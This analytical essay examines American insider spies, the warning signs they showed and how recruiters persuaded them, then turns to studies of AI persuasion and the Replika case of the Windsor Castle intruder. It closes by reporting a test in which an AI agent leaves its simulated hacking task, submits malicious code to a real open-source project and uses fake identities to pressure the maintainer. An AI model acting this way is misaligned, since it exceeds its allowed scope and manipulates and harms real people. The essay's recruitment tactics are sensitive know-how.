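| 1991 | She admits having told the DIA that the 1982 incident took place in 1979 | A security reviewer notes a tendency to "twist the truth"; the DIA renews her access |
| February 1996 | She leaves the Pentagon one evening during a crisis over Cuba | A coworker finds it odd and reports her in April |
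| November 1996 | A DIA investigator interviews her | He cannot substantiate the coworker's suspicions |

She also owed money to Johns Hopkins. She finished her coursework in the spring of 1984 and told the DIA in 1985 that she held her degree, but the university did not formally grant it until 1988. On a 1991 security form, she wrote that she had paid the debt. A researcher looking for financial trouble around the time of her recruitment could count this debt, but many graduates owe their university money, and the inspectors do not suggest that it influenced her.

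She had disappointments later in her career too. After a promotion in December 1988, she waited more than 10 years for the next one, and the DIA twice turned her down for a leadership course. If she had started spying in 1993 and sold secrets to Moscow, investigators would probably have listed both as stressors. But they came too late to explain why she started spying, and she described her working conditions as superb.

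The public record contains very little about whether Montes had gone through a crisis before 1984. The government blacked out the review's sections on her early years, education, religion and health. It also removed part of a sentence in which she described a personal sensitivity that had helped drive her decision. So an outside reader can't conclude that her private life was calm.

Officials who studied the case treated belief as only part of the explanation. They called her decision "coolly deliberate", but attributed it partly to an immature personality and a wish to retaliate against authority. The inspectors wrote that she, unlike Ames and Hanssen, was not motivated by low self-esteem, but elsewhere they described her work as a mask for "psychological insecurities". These assessments date from after her arrest. In 1980, when the FBI first investigated her for a government job, people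 who knew her described her as loyal, very moral and compassionate.

### Political views as a warning sign

Montes's opinions were the most obvious clue to her motive, and officials knew about them early. But the DIA had given her access to highly restricted intelligence under a waiver in February 1986, four months before an investigator asked about her loyalty. The agency wanted her to start quickly because it had few analysts on Central America.

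Even without the waiver, her opinions would have been weak evidence. According to the inspectors, most of the students and professors at Johns Hopkins shared her view that US policy in the region was unjust, so that view did not distinguish her from the students who held it and never worked for Cuba. Reality Winner's political posts were weak evidence for the same reason.

After the 1986 interview, Montes became more careful about what she said. Many colleagues still knew her views on Nicaragua and Cuba, but apparently none thought them extreme enough to worry about. One of her senior supervisors knew she leaned left politically and never doubted her loyalty.

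### The evening at the Pentagon

Shaw and Sellers give two examples of concerning behavior by Montes. She alienated colleagues in her field, and she reportedly left an urgent meeting at the Pentagon during a crisis.

The crisis began on February 24, 1996, when Cuba shot down aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a group of Cuban exiles in Florida. Montes spent most of the next morning, a Sunday, reading reports at the DIA, then arrived at the Pentagon at about 11 a.m. She said she was exhausted when she left, sometime between 8 and 10 p.m. A coworker who had heard about it secondhand later said that she should have stayed until 10, but had taken a phone call, become visibly agitated and left at 8.

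According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, she left at the end of a long working day. Even if the coworker was right about the time, she had been at the Pentagon for about nine hours. She continued working there for roughly two weeks. A supervisor with no other reason to suspect her would have had little reason to ask why she went home, and tiredness would have been a reasonable explanation.

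Montes's coldness would not have been a useful warning sign either, because her supervisors thought she wanted to get back to work. She seldom left her desk and avoided office parties, and some colleagues called her "la otra", Spanish for "the other" or "the outsider". She later said she had kept people at a distance so that personal relationships would not interfere with her spying. Her aloofness may therefore have been partly a result of the espionage, although some of it was probably just her character.

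Shaw and Sellers also count her travel as a predisposition. They mention summers with her family in Puerto Rico, where her father supported independence, and a year of college in Madrid, where they think Cuban intelligence may have recruited her. The inspectors place her recruitment several years later, in Washington and New York. Nobody could have learned much from this travel beforehand, because Puerto Rico is part of the United States and a year in Madrid is an ordinary part of many language degrees.

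### The coworker's report

The coworker was also suspicious because, the day before the aircraft were shot down, Montes had arranged for US officials to debrief representatives of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank that had just taken retired American officers to Cuba. Soon after the attack, one of the center's representatives told the press that the US government shared the blame. The coworker suspected that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated these events, with help from Montes, to influence American opinion.

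The DIA's investigator did not interview her until November 13, about seven months after the report. At first she thought the interview was part of her routine reinvestigation. When she realized it was about the aircraft, she relaxed and answered every question satisfactorily. Other officials confirmed her account of the debriefing. The routine reinvestigation found nothing of concern either, and in 1997 the DIA gave her access to more secret programs.

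The coworker was right to suspect Montes, but the investigator was checking a specific theory about one set of events, and clearing her of it did not show that she was loyal. To go further, the investigator would have had to justify a much more intrusive inquiry into a highly regarded analyst, mostly on the basis of her opinions, a meeting that was part of her job, and her behavior on one evening.

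The report may still have helped. By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, and one of its main leads was that the person had traveled to the US base at Guantanamo Bay. The DIA investigator, Scott Carmichael, later wrote that when he heard about the search in 2000, he remembered Montes. In 1996 she had been one of thousands of employees, and her odd behavior meant little until investigators had facts about a particular spy to compare it with.

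### The Myerses and Rocha

Kendall Myers was teaching at the State Department's training institute when he visited Cuba in December 1978. In his diary of the trip, which the FBI later quoted in court papers, he wrote that recent months had made him bitter and that watching the evening news was radicalizing him. In 1979 a Cuban official visited him and Gwendolyn, his future wife, in South Dakota, and the two agreed to work for Cuba. He later became an intelligence analyst at the State Department. The FBI arrested the couple in 2009, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison and her to 81 months.

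Myers's diary is better evidence of motive than anything Montes said in prison, because he wrote it before he became a spy. It describes anger about politics, not about his job or finances. But press accounts after his arrest reported that he had been the driver in a 1975 accident that killed a teenage girl, and that his first marriage had ended a few years before his recruitment. PERSEREC's coders probably would not have counted either event, because they looked only at the six months before the spying began.

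Manuel Rocha joined the State Department in 1981 and became ambassador to Bolivia. He told an undercover FBI agent that he had used a right-wing persona as cover. He pleaded guilty in 2024 to acting as an agent of Cuba, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

A security officer looking for sympathy with Cuba would have found the opposite in Rocha, who posed as an anti-communist. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that a Cuban defector had given a tip about him to Félix Rodríguez, a former CIA operative, in 2006. Rodríguez passed it on, but suspected at the time that it was an attempt to smear a fellow anti-communist. Rocha's pretended views apparently protected him even after the defector had named him.

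Because he pleaded guilty, no trial examined his life in detail. Very little is public about his finances or state of mind before he began working for Cuba, possibly as early as the 1970s.

### Nathan Laatsch

Laatsch offered his help without being recruited. He had joined the DIA in 2019 and worked as an IT specialist in its Insider Threat Division, which is meant to detect people who betray the agency. In March 2025 the FBI received a tip that he was willing to give classified information to a friendly foreign government. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, identifies the country as Germany, citing The Washington Post. According to Fox News, he said he did not "agree or align" with the Trump administration's values.

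Gokmen (2026) reports in *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info* that an undercover FBI agent posed as a representative of the foreign government. Laatsch transcribed classified information at work and left it on a thumb drive in a park in northern Virginia. He later said he was interested in citizenship and "not opposed to other compensation", but did not need "material compensation". In May he copied more material and hid it in his clothing.

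Agents arrested him on May 29, 2025. He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026 (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). A judge is due to sentence him on January 27, 2027.

These accounts mention no debt, divorce or trouble at work, but prosecutors had little reason to look for such problems once he had handed documents to an FBI agent. His motive was also mixed, because he objected to his own government but wanted a new citizenship in return. That could appeal to someone who admired another country or to someone who simply wanted to leave his own.

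Laatsch's case also shows that a spy who acts from belief can be caught quickly. The FBI arrested him less than three months after the tip. A volunteer has to make an offer to someone, and the FBI learned of his offer before he is known to have handed anything over.

### Did belief replace a crisis or hide one?

The simplest explanation for these cases is that belief, rather than a personal crisis, motivated the spies. Someone who thinks a government is killing innocent people may help its opponents without the pressure of debt or divorce. Montes, for example, said she had a moral obligation to help Nicaragua and Cuba and could not have lived with herself otherwise.

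But her beliefs changed with events. In 1990 Nicaraguans voted out the left-wing government, which removed her original reason for spying. She kept spying and decided that Cuba itself now needed protection from an American invasion. This may have been a sincere extension of the same belief. By then she also had a five-year relationship with Cuban officers who, she said, "were very good to me", and a sense of importance that she would have lost by stopping.

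The other explanation is that these spies had troubles like everyone else's but hid them well. Montes was certainly disciplined. She memorized classified information instead of taking documents out of the building. She searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her job, so she avoided the unusual searches that gave other insiders away. She knew when she applied to the DIA that it didn't polygraph applicants, and she later passed a polygraph test.

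This explains why Montes's colleagues noticed so little after 1985, but not why so little is known about any crisis before she agreed to spy, when she had less reason to hide one and still argued openly about politics with her classmates. Medical records, credit files, letters and diaries from that earlier period could test the two explanations. If belief had replaced crisis, they would show that people like Montes had no more trouble in those years than their classmates did. If these spies were good at concealment, the records would show problems that their colleagues missed. But the most relevant pages on Montes are blacked out, and hardly anything on Rocha is public.

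The recruiter's preferences may also affect how many signs a spy shows. Cuban intelligence generally recruited people through ideology instead of money, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. A service that wants someone to pass background checks and stay in place for decades has good reason to avoid people with large debts or drinking problems. If Cuba did avoid them, that may explain why these cases show few signs, and other people who spied from belief could show more.

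Some people who acted from belief still showed warning signs. Jonathan Pollard said he spied out of loyalty to Israel, although he also took money. According to Shaw and Sellers, he threatened to sue his supervisor and told dramatic lies about kidnapping and torture. Chelsea Manning, who leaked for political reasons, had one of the longest records of visible trouble of any recent insider.

### The effect of long survival

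Spies who last for decades are unusual whatever their motive. Herbig and Wiskoff found that only a fifth of known cases lasted five years or longer, and Montes, the Myerses and Rocha all lasted far longer than that. People who drink at work or spend money they can't explain are more likely to be caught early, so the spies who last will tend to show fewer signs.

Suppose 100 people spy from belief and 100 for money, and half of each group show clear warning signs. In the first five years, investigators catch 40 of the 50 in each group who show signs and 20 of the 50 who don't. That leaves 10 with signs and 30 without in each group, so a quarter of the spies who last more than five years show signs. Comparing the believers who last that long with all the spies who wanted money would make signs look half as common among believers, even though motive made no difference.

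A Defense Department official made a similar point to the inspectors about Montes. "We only really catch the dumb spies," the official said, adding that Montes was caught by luck.

A fairer comparison would set the Cuban cases beside people who spied for money for about as long. John Walker spied for about 20 years. Hanssen spied in three separate periods over more than 20 years and received over $600,000. Laatsch belongs with the many volunteers whom the authorities stopped at their first attempt. PERSEREC's database records motive and how long the spying lasted, so its researchers could sort cases by both before counting debts and crises, but they would find only a handful of long-lasting spies in each group.

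## What signs appear in people whom a recruiter persuaded?

Of the 67 American offenders who began spying in 1990 or later, Herbig classes 60 percent (about 40 people) as volunteers and 40 percent (about 27) as recruits. Foreign intelligence services recruited about 16 of the 27, and family or friends recruited the other 11.

Some cases could fit more than one of these groups. Mariam Thompson, a linguist who worked for the US military in Iraq, met a Lebanese man online through a member of her family. More than two years later, he asked her for secrets to pass to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group. A researcher could reasonably classify her as recruited by a foreign organization or by someone close to her.

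### Do recruits show different signs?

Disgruntlement was a more common motive among volunteers than among people recruited by family or friends. But that doesn't show whether volunteers had more debts, divorces or trouble at work beforehand. Herbig's table of personal crises doesn't separate the two groups, and with only 27 recent recruits, any difference could easily be due to chance.

The two groups also run different risks of being caught. Recent volunteers most often began by contacting a foreign embassy, offering their services to strangers who may be under surveillance. Volunteers can also misjudge the person they are dealing with. The Justice Department's *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2021), filed in Mariam Thompson's case, describes Ryan Anderson, a National Guardsman whose unit was due to go to Iraq in 2004. He posted on an extremist website and began emailing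 someone he took for an extremist. That person reported him to the FBI, and undercover agents posing as al-Qaeda members then met him and collected the evidence.

Because a buyer has already approached them, recruits may be more likely than volunteers to get past the first contact and to spy long enough for signs such as unexplained spending to appear. A simple count could therefore show more signs among recruits even if both groups had been equally troubled at the start.

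### What a recruiter looks for

In *Red Flags Reimagined*, an article from West Point Press, LeTellier (2023) describes recruitment from the recruiter's side. As a CIA operations officer, he recruited about a dozen sources overseas. He came to believe that many of his targets had already decided, consciously or not, to do anything that would improve their situation, including betraying their country. His task was to make the right offer at the right time.

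He therefore looked for signs that someone was predisposed to accept, then waited for "critical events that would move my target to action". He compares this to looking for early indicators on the critical path. He lists a failed promotion and a bad performance review among the events that can lead an employee to steal data. Either could be an opportunity for a recruiter as well as a warning for an employer.

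Recruiters have practical reasons to begin with people under strain. Getting to know a target takes time, and a target who refuses may report the approach. A recruiter can offer a person in difficulty money, sympathy or a sense of importance. He may also learn about the difficulty before the employer does, since people tell a new friend things they would not tell a supervisor.

LeTellier's account is useful because few recruiters describe their methods publicly, but it covers only about a dozen people, all of whom agreed to spy. He doesn't say how many people with similar problems turned him down, or how many of his sources had no obvious problem. His sources were also foreigners spying for the United States, who may differ from Americans who spy for someone else.

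Shaw and Sellers suggest that intelligence officers could use the critical-pathway model in the same way. A prospective source's total score could help officers judge whether that person is likely to accept an approach, and later scores could show whether the person's situation has changed. But Shaw and Sellers add that a score might also show that someone is too risky to recruit. A heavy drinker who quarrels with everyone may be willing to spy but could soon lose his job or get caught.

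A careful recruiter may prefer someone with a hidden problem and a good record at work. If so, the problems that coworkers notice most easily would be less common among recruits than among volunteers, whom no recruiter chose.

The mix of recruits would also depend on how many people the recruiter approaches. Suppose one in 10 people under serious strain would agree to spy, and one in 100 of everyone else. These invented rates are far too high, but only the ratio between them matters here. A recruiter who carefully chooses 100 targets, 80 of them under strain, would gain about eight recruits, nearly all of them under strain. A recruiter who messages 1,000 people at random, 100 of them under strain, would gain about 10 recruits who were under strain and nine who were not.

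Strain makes people 10 times as likely to agree in both examples. But in the second, almost half the recruits would have no serious trouble for anyone to notice. Online contact makes this kind of recruitment more practical, because recruiters can send messages with little effort and stay abroad.

### David Slater

David Slater gave secrets to someone he had met on a foreign dating website who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. He had retired from the Army as a lieutenant colonel at the end of 2020, then become a civilian Air Force employee at US Strategic Command in Nebraska. From February to April 2022, he attended classified briefings on Russia's war against Ukraine and exchanged messages with this person.

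The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) quotes nine of this person's messages. On March 7, she asked Slater whether a report about Russian troops could be trusted. Four days later, she asked what was on the screens "in the special room". By March 15, she was calling him "my secret informant love!" because he had told her something before it appeared in the Ukrainian news. He sent her classified information about military targets on March 28 and about Russian military capabilities on April 13.

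In these messages, the recruiter first asks for his opinion of a news report and later asks about the contents of a classified workplace. The recruiter asks for only a little more each time, with affection and praise throughout. Prosecutors chose the messages, so the full correspondence may have been less orderly.

In August 2021, Slater signed a secrecy agreement and took at least seven training courses on handling classified information, including two on recognizing and reporting attempts by foreign intelligence services to obtain it. The earliest disclosure that prosecutors dated came seven months later.

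The public record contains few earlier signs in Slater's case. The critical-pathway model could count his retirement after a long military career as a stressor, but he retired more than a year before the messages. The indictment doesn't mention debt, family trouble, problems at work or any payment. Courthouse News' *Retired Army officer pleads guilty to sharing secrets on foreign dating website* (2025) reports that nobody at his plea hearing explained why he had done it. The judge said that Slater had been receiving mental health services while on release, but that was more than a year after his arrest, so it is weak evidence of his state of mind in 2022.

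Slater may have been lonely, enjoyed being important to someone, or wanted to help Ukraine. The messages would have appealed to all three motives, since the supposed woman called him beloved, praised his information, and asked whether NATO had a secret plan "to help us".

His colleagues had little chance of noticing the disclosures because he learned the information at briefings he attended for his job. He didn't need to search for files or carry documents out of the building. The most obvious sign was the correspondence, but others would have known about it only if he had told someone.

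Agents arrested Slater in March 2024, almost two years after the last message in the indictment. The indictment doesn't include how they found out. Brading, in *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*, credits a joint investigation by the FBI and the Air Force Office of Special Investigations but doesn't say what started it. In October 2025, a judge sentenced Slater to 70 months in prison.

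It's also unclear whether an intelligence service was involved. According to AP's *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years for sharing classified* (2025), court documents don't identify the other person or indicate whether she was working for Ukraine or Russia. Slater's case shows that remote persuasion can obtain secrets, but the person who persuaded him may have been either a trained intelligence officer or a private person curious about the war.

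### Mariam Thompson

Mariam Thompson was born in Lebanon in 1958, fled its civil war, married an American in Saudi Arabia and became a US citizen in 1993. Her husband died in 2002, leaving her with four children. She remarried, but the marriage was turbulent and ended in divorce in 2004. She was struggling financially when she became a contract linguist for the military in 2006.

These are familiar warning signs, but they came about 14 to 18 years before she began spying, so PERSEREC's coders would not have counted them as recent crises. In between, she worked in Iraq, Afghanistan and Kuwait and received higher and higher clearances. When an interviewer asked during her first background investigation what should happen to spies, she said "prison for life, alone with no contact with anyone, ever".

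She met the Lebanese man through social media in 2017. According to the *Statement of Offense in Support of Plea of Guilty* (2021), whose facts she accepted when she pleaded guilty, they often spoke by video several times a day. She believed he was wealthy and well connected. He said he was interested in marrying her, and she decided to marry him when she retired, although they had never met in person.

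He also told her he had contacts in Hezbollah and had received a ring from its leader, Hassan Nasrallah. He knew she worked for the US military as a linguist, but he didn't ask her for classified information until January 2020.

On January 3, 2020, a US drone strike in Baghdad killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and the founder of Kata'ib Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed militia in Iraq. The man contacted her in distress and asked who had helped the United States find Soleimani. She understood that Hezbollah wanted the names. She agreed to provide them because she believed he would otherwise end the relationship and not marry her.

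At first she memorized details or wrote them on sticky notes, copied them out in her living quarters, and held the copies up during video calls so he could take screenshots. He praised her, told her his contacts were pleased, and asked for more detail. She then began assembling her own reports from several classified files and photographing them with a phone she had brought into the secure area. She closed each report without saving it so there would be no copy on the system.

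She gave him information on at least eight people who were secretly helping US forces. She refused to identify several others she felt personally connected to. The Justice Department cites this as proof that she acted of her own free will. It also shows that the man's influence had limits, even when she thought her marriage depended on pleasing him.

The strongest sign was her computer activity. The *Thompson Affidavit* (2020), which supported the first charge against her, describes a "notable shift" in her use of classified systems, beginning on December 30, 2019. Over the next six weeks, she opened about 57 files on eight human sources without needing them for her work. The FBI arrested her on February 27, less than two months after the drone strike. It is unclear whether the computer records first drew attention to her or confirmed an earlier suspicion.

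According to the affidavit, she was opening these files four days before the strike on Soleimani, but according to the later statement, she began only after the strike, when the man asked her to. He may have asked earlier than she admitted, perhaps after the US airstrikes on Kata'ib Hezbollah on December 29. She may have started looking on her own, or investigators may at first have counted some files that she had a legitimate reason to open. She had been at the base only since mid-December, so there was little normal activity there for comparison. If she did start before he asked, persuasion explains less of the case than her plea suggests.

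It is also uncertain whether the man was a recruiter from the beginning. A patient intelligence officer might well wait more than two years before asking for anything. But the relationship could also have been genuine at first, with Hezbollah deciding to use it only after Soleimani's death. Prosecutors say Hezbollah was exploiting her romantic interest, which fits either explanation.

At her sentencing in June 2021, the linguist said, "I just wanted to have someone to love me in my old age." Stars and Stripes' *Pentagon linguist sentenced to 23 years for exposing US sources in Iraq* (2021) reports that the judge found her sympathetic and gave her 23 years instead of the 30 that prosecutors wanted. She was asking for leniency, but her statement fits the rest of the evidence. Prosecutors agreed that she had not been seeking direct financial gain, and the closest thing to a payment was the prospect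 of a comfortable retirement in Lebanon.

### Korbein Schultz and Kevin Mallory

Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst in his twenties, leaked defense secrets for money. According to the Justice Department, he held a Top Secret clearance and conspired with a person living in Hong Kong whom he suspected of having ties to the Chinese government. AFP's *US soldier Korbein Schultz jailed for selling defence secrets to China* reports that he received $42,000 and shared at least 92 sensitive documents. Some were about US forces and exercises in South Korea and the Philippines.

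Prosecutors date the conspiracy from June 2022 to his arrest at Fort Campbell in March 2024. Over those 21 months, he received an average of about $2,000 a month. That would be a useful addition to a sergeant's pay, but he could have spent it without buying anything that coworkers would question, so the money might have been easier to see in his bank records than in the way he lived.

He pleaded guilty in August 2024, and a judge later sentenced him to 84 months in prison. The plea establishes what he did and that he took bribes, but taking them doesn't show that he was short of money beforehand. PERSEREC's figures on motives suggest that many people who spy for money had no known debts.

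Kevin Mallory was a covert CIA case officer and then a senior officer at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Justice Department says he began selling classified information to the Chinese government after he retired from government, and lied about it when the FBI confronted him. A jury convicted him, and he received a 20-year sentence.

His case shows a gap in warning systems that rely on coworkers. A retired officer still knows the agency's secrets but no longer has a supervisor or colleagues there to notice new money, a change in behavior or a foreign contact. His experience as a CIA case officer didn't protect him, even though case officers recruit and manage foreign sources and he would have known how such relationships work.

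### Signs that come from the recruiter

The table compares the three people who were still working for the government or its contractors when they disclosed secrets.

| | David Slater | Mariam Thompson | Korbein Schultz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Supposed woman in Ukraine | Lebanese man she hoped to marry | Person living in Hong Kong |
| What the contact gave or promised | Affection and praise | Praise and marriage | $42,000 |
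| Period of the offense | February to April 2022 | About two months, to February 2020 | June 2022 to March 2024 |
| Arrest | March 2024 | February 2020 | March 2024 |
| What others might have noticed at work | Very little, as he used briefings he attended for his job | Searches outside her work and a phone in a secure area | Collection of documents, and possibly extra spending |

Most of the signs in the last row began with the betrayal or soon after it. Only Schultz is known to have received money, so a search for unexplained income would probably have missed Slater and Thompson. A search for unusual computer use might have found Thompson, and it did provide evidence against her, but it would probably have missed Slater.

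The relationships began before the disclosures, so in principle they could have given earlier warning. Thompson had known the man for more than two years when he first asked for secrets. If she had told a security officer that she planned to marry a foreigner she had never met, who claimed to know members of Hezbollah, the military could have moved her to less sensitive work before January 2020.

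The relationship was alarming because of what the man had said about Hezbollah, and only she could have reported those remarks. A foreign relationship alone would have been much weaker evidence, because the military needs linguists who grew up speaking Arabic, and many of them have relatives or partners abroad.

After Schultz pleaded guilty, the head of the Army's counterintelligence command also called for self-reporting, saying that any soldier asked for sensitive information should report it within 24 hours. Self-reporting works best when the request comes from a stranger, and much less well when the soldier loves the person asking or when the first request is too mild to seem like a request for secrets.

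### Can persuasion work without earlier strain?

Shaw and Sellers claim that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. If that is true, even a skilled recruiter would fail unless the target already had some weakness. LeTellier's experience gives this some support, but he was looking for people with weaknesses, so finding them is not surprising.

Thompson's case suggests that the relationship itself can also create the strain. For more than two years it seems to have made her life better. Then the man demanded secrets, and she stood to lose the future she had planned. That pressure was as real as a debt or a divorce, but it came from the person recruiting her. She gave in within days, which left little time for anyone to notice. In the usual account of a personal crisis, the trouble builds for months before the person acts.

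Her loneliness may have made her easier to persuade. But many people who have lost a spouse and live far from their families are lonely, and she had done sensitive work for more than a decade without any known betrayal. Her case is close to an example of persuasion without much earlier strain, unless loneliness counts as a serious predisposition, in which case a very large number of people have one.

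Slater's case might be a clearer example, but too little about his life is public to say.

FBI undercover operations come closer to a test, because agents control the approach. Robert Hoffman, a former Navy cryptologic technician, gave secrets to agents posing as Russian intelligence officers after saying he wanted payment or help finding a job, which are ordinary things to want. But the FBI doesn't make such offers to a random sample of people with clearances, so these cases can't show how many untroubled people would accept.

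A better study would compare people who agreed to a recruiter's request with people who reported a similar one. Security offices should have records of the second group, because employees are supposed to report these requests. Researchers could check both groups' debts, family troubles and work records from the months before the first contact. If those who agreed had no more trouble than those who reported, the recruiter's skill or relationship with the person would probably matter more than earlier strain. The comparison would leave out people who ignored the request and told nobody, who may be the largest group.

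## What is known about AI systems persuading people to act?

An AI system can exchange messages with someone for months, as David Slater's and Mariam Thompson's contacts did. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI system could persuade a cleared employee to disclose secrets. Researchers have instead measured how well AI changes people's opinions and gets them to donate money or sign petitions, all of which are much easier than getting someone to give up secrets.

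### Changing opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with several groups of human persuaders. The experiments involved 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Five of the eight researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI, and then rated the statement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. The table shows how much more each persuader moved people's ratings than the control conversation did.

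| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | n/a | About 13 |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

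The AI's lead came mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

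This speed may be of little use to a recruiter. Slater's and Thompson's contacts relied on affection and praise and did not need to win a debate. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that their participants were strangers, so AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. Producing arguments quickly could matter more with someone like Ana Montes, whom Cuban intelligence recruited through her political beliefs.

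### Getting people to give money or sign a petition

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and measured how much of it they donated to Save the Children. Beforehand, the participants chatted with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity in earlier years.

People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from these figures. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is much less certain than the finding that AI did better.

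The AI had a smaller lead over the canvassers in getting people to donate at all. The share who donated something was six percentage points higher with the AI. This figure is more relevant to espionage, because a recruiter first needs the person to agree.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted only people who went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive AI conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

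The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. If espionage worked the same way, an AI would more easily prompt a sympathizer to act than turn a loyal employee against the government.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. One of them, commitment escalation, builds from small agreements to larger ones, much as Slater's contact did, and it raised signing by 20.6 points. Giving people information about the issue raised it by 16.2 points, and combining all the techniques raised it by 23.7. These differences are small. The researchers, who paid participants to talk to an AI, suggest that getting people to engage with one at all may be a bigger obstacle than choosing the right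 technique.

Signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, whereas an employee with a security clearance who passes on secrets breaks a signed agreement and risks years in prison. Nobody knows how to use a 20-point rise in signatures to estimate the chance that such an employee would agree to pass on secrets, and that chance could be close to zero.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

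Two other studies used shorter intervals. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reported shifts in moral judgments that were still present after two weeks. That study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result barely reached statistical significance.

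The fading of the persuasive effect would protect an employee less if the persuader could come back every day. None of these experiments involved a long relationship like Thompson's, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. A recruiter also doesn't need to change an employee's mind permanently, because the employee can't take a secret back after passing it on.

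### Who is easiest to persuade?

AI was more persuasive than humans in nearly every group that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. Its advantage was larger among people who had initially disagreed with the policy and among those who knew less about the issue. Among initial opponents, 48 percent supported the policy after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. But these tests mostly compare AI with humans, so a group could show a large advantage for AI and still be hard for anyone to persuade.

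No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether lonely or distressed people are easier for an AI to persuade. In a related study, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to a companion chatbot or to word games for three weeks. They expected lonelier people to come to see the chatbot as more human. They also asked whether vulnerable people would be more open to the chatbot's effects on their relationships with other people, which is different from being more likely to do what it asks.

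Using AI could also contribute to loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI for two weeks reported less loneliness than a control group, and still did two weeks later. An investigator could not assume that a lonely employee who used a chatbot heavily was lonely first.

### The Windsor Castle intruder

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. For the previous three weeks he had been having long conversations with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the AI app Replika.

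*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives the fullest account of Chail's state of mind, based on six days of psychiatric evidence. He told one psychiatrist that he had formed his plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar in India. He applied for police and military jobs that spring, partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on November 9 and joined Replika on December 2, so the chatbot did not give him the idea.

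Some of the chatbot's replies encouraged Chail's plan, and others gave him reason to abandon it. On December 11, it told him that his purpose was to live. On December 22, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. Two days later, it told him it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death. After his arrest, Chail said he had given himself up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted this explanation.

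Two of the three psychiatrists thought Chail was psychotic at the time. The third, Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, did not. They disagreed less about the chatbot. Dr Brown, one of the two, said Chail's lonely, depressed and suicidal state would have made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement, and Blackwood thought its supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions.

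Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by December, and possibly as early as September, but that he had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill. The Journal reports that Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody and a further five on extended licence.

Chail had many troubles before he started using the chatbot. He said he had been sexually abused as a child and had heard voices since then. His twin sister had left for university, his grandmother had died, and he had failed to get into the police or the armed forces. Given these troubles, nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without Replika. His case also differs from recruitment, where a recruiter has to get someone to accept a plan that isn't their own. Chail brought his own plan to the chatbot, and its replies mostly went along with it.

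### An AI agent and a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI system tried to win a real person's cooperation without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the attempt, which happened during a test of AI agents, systems that work through long tasks on their own. AISI had asked the agents to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network.

One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, moved from the simulation's targets to an open-source project on the public internet. Anyone can propose a change to the project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent submitted malicious code, then created several fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it.

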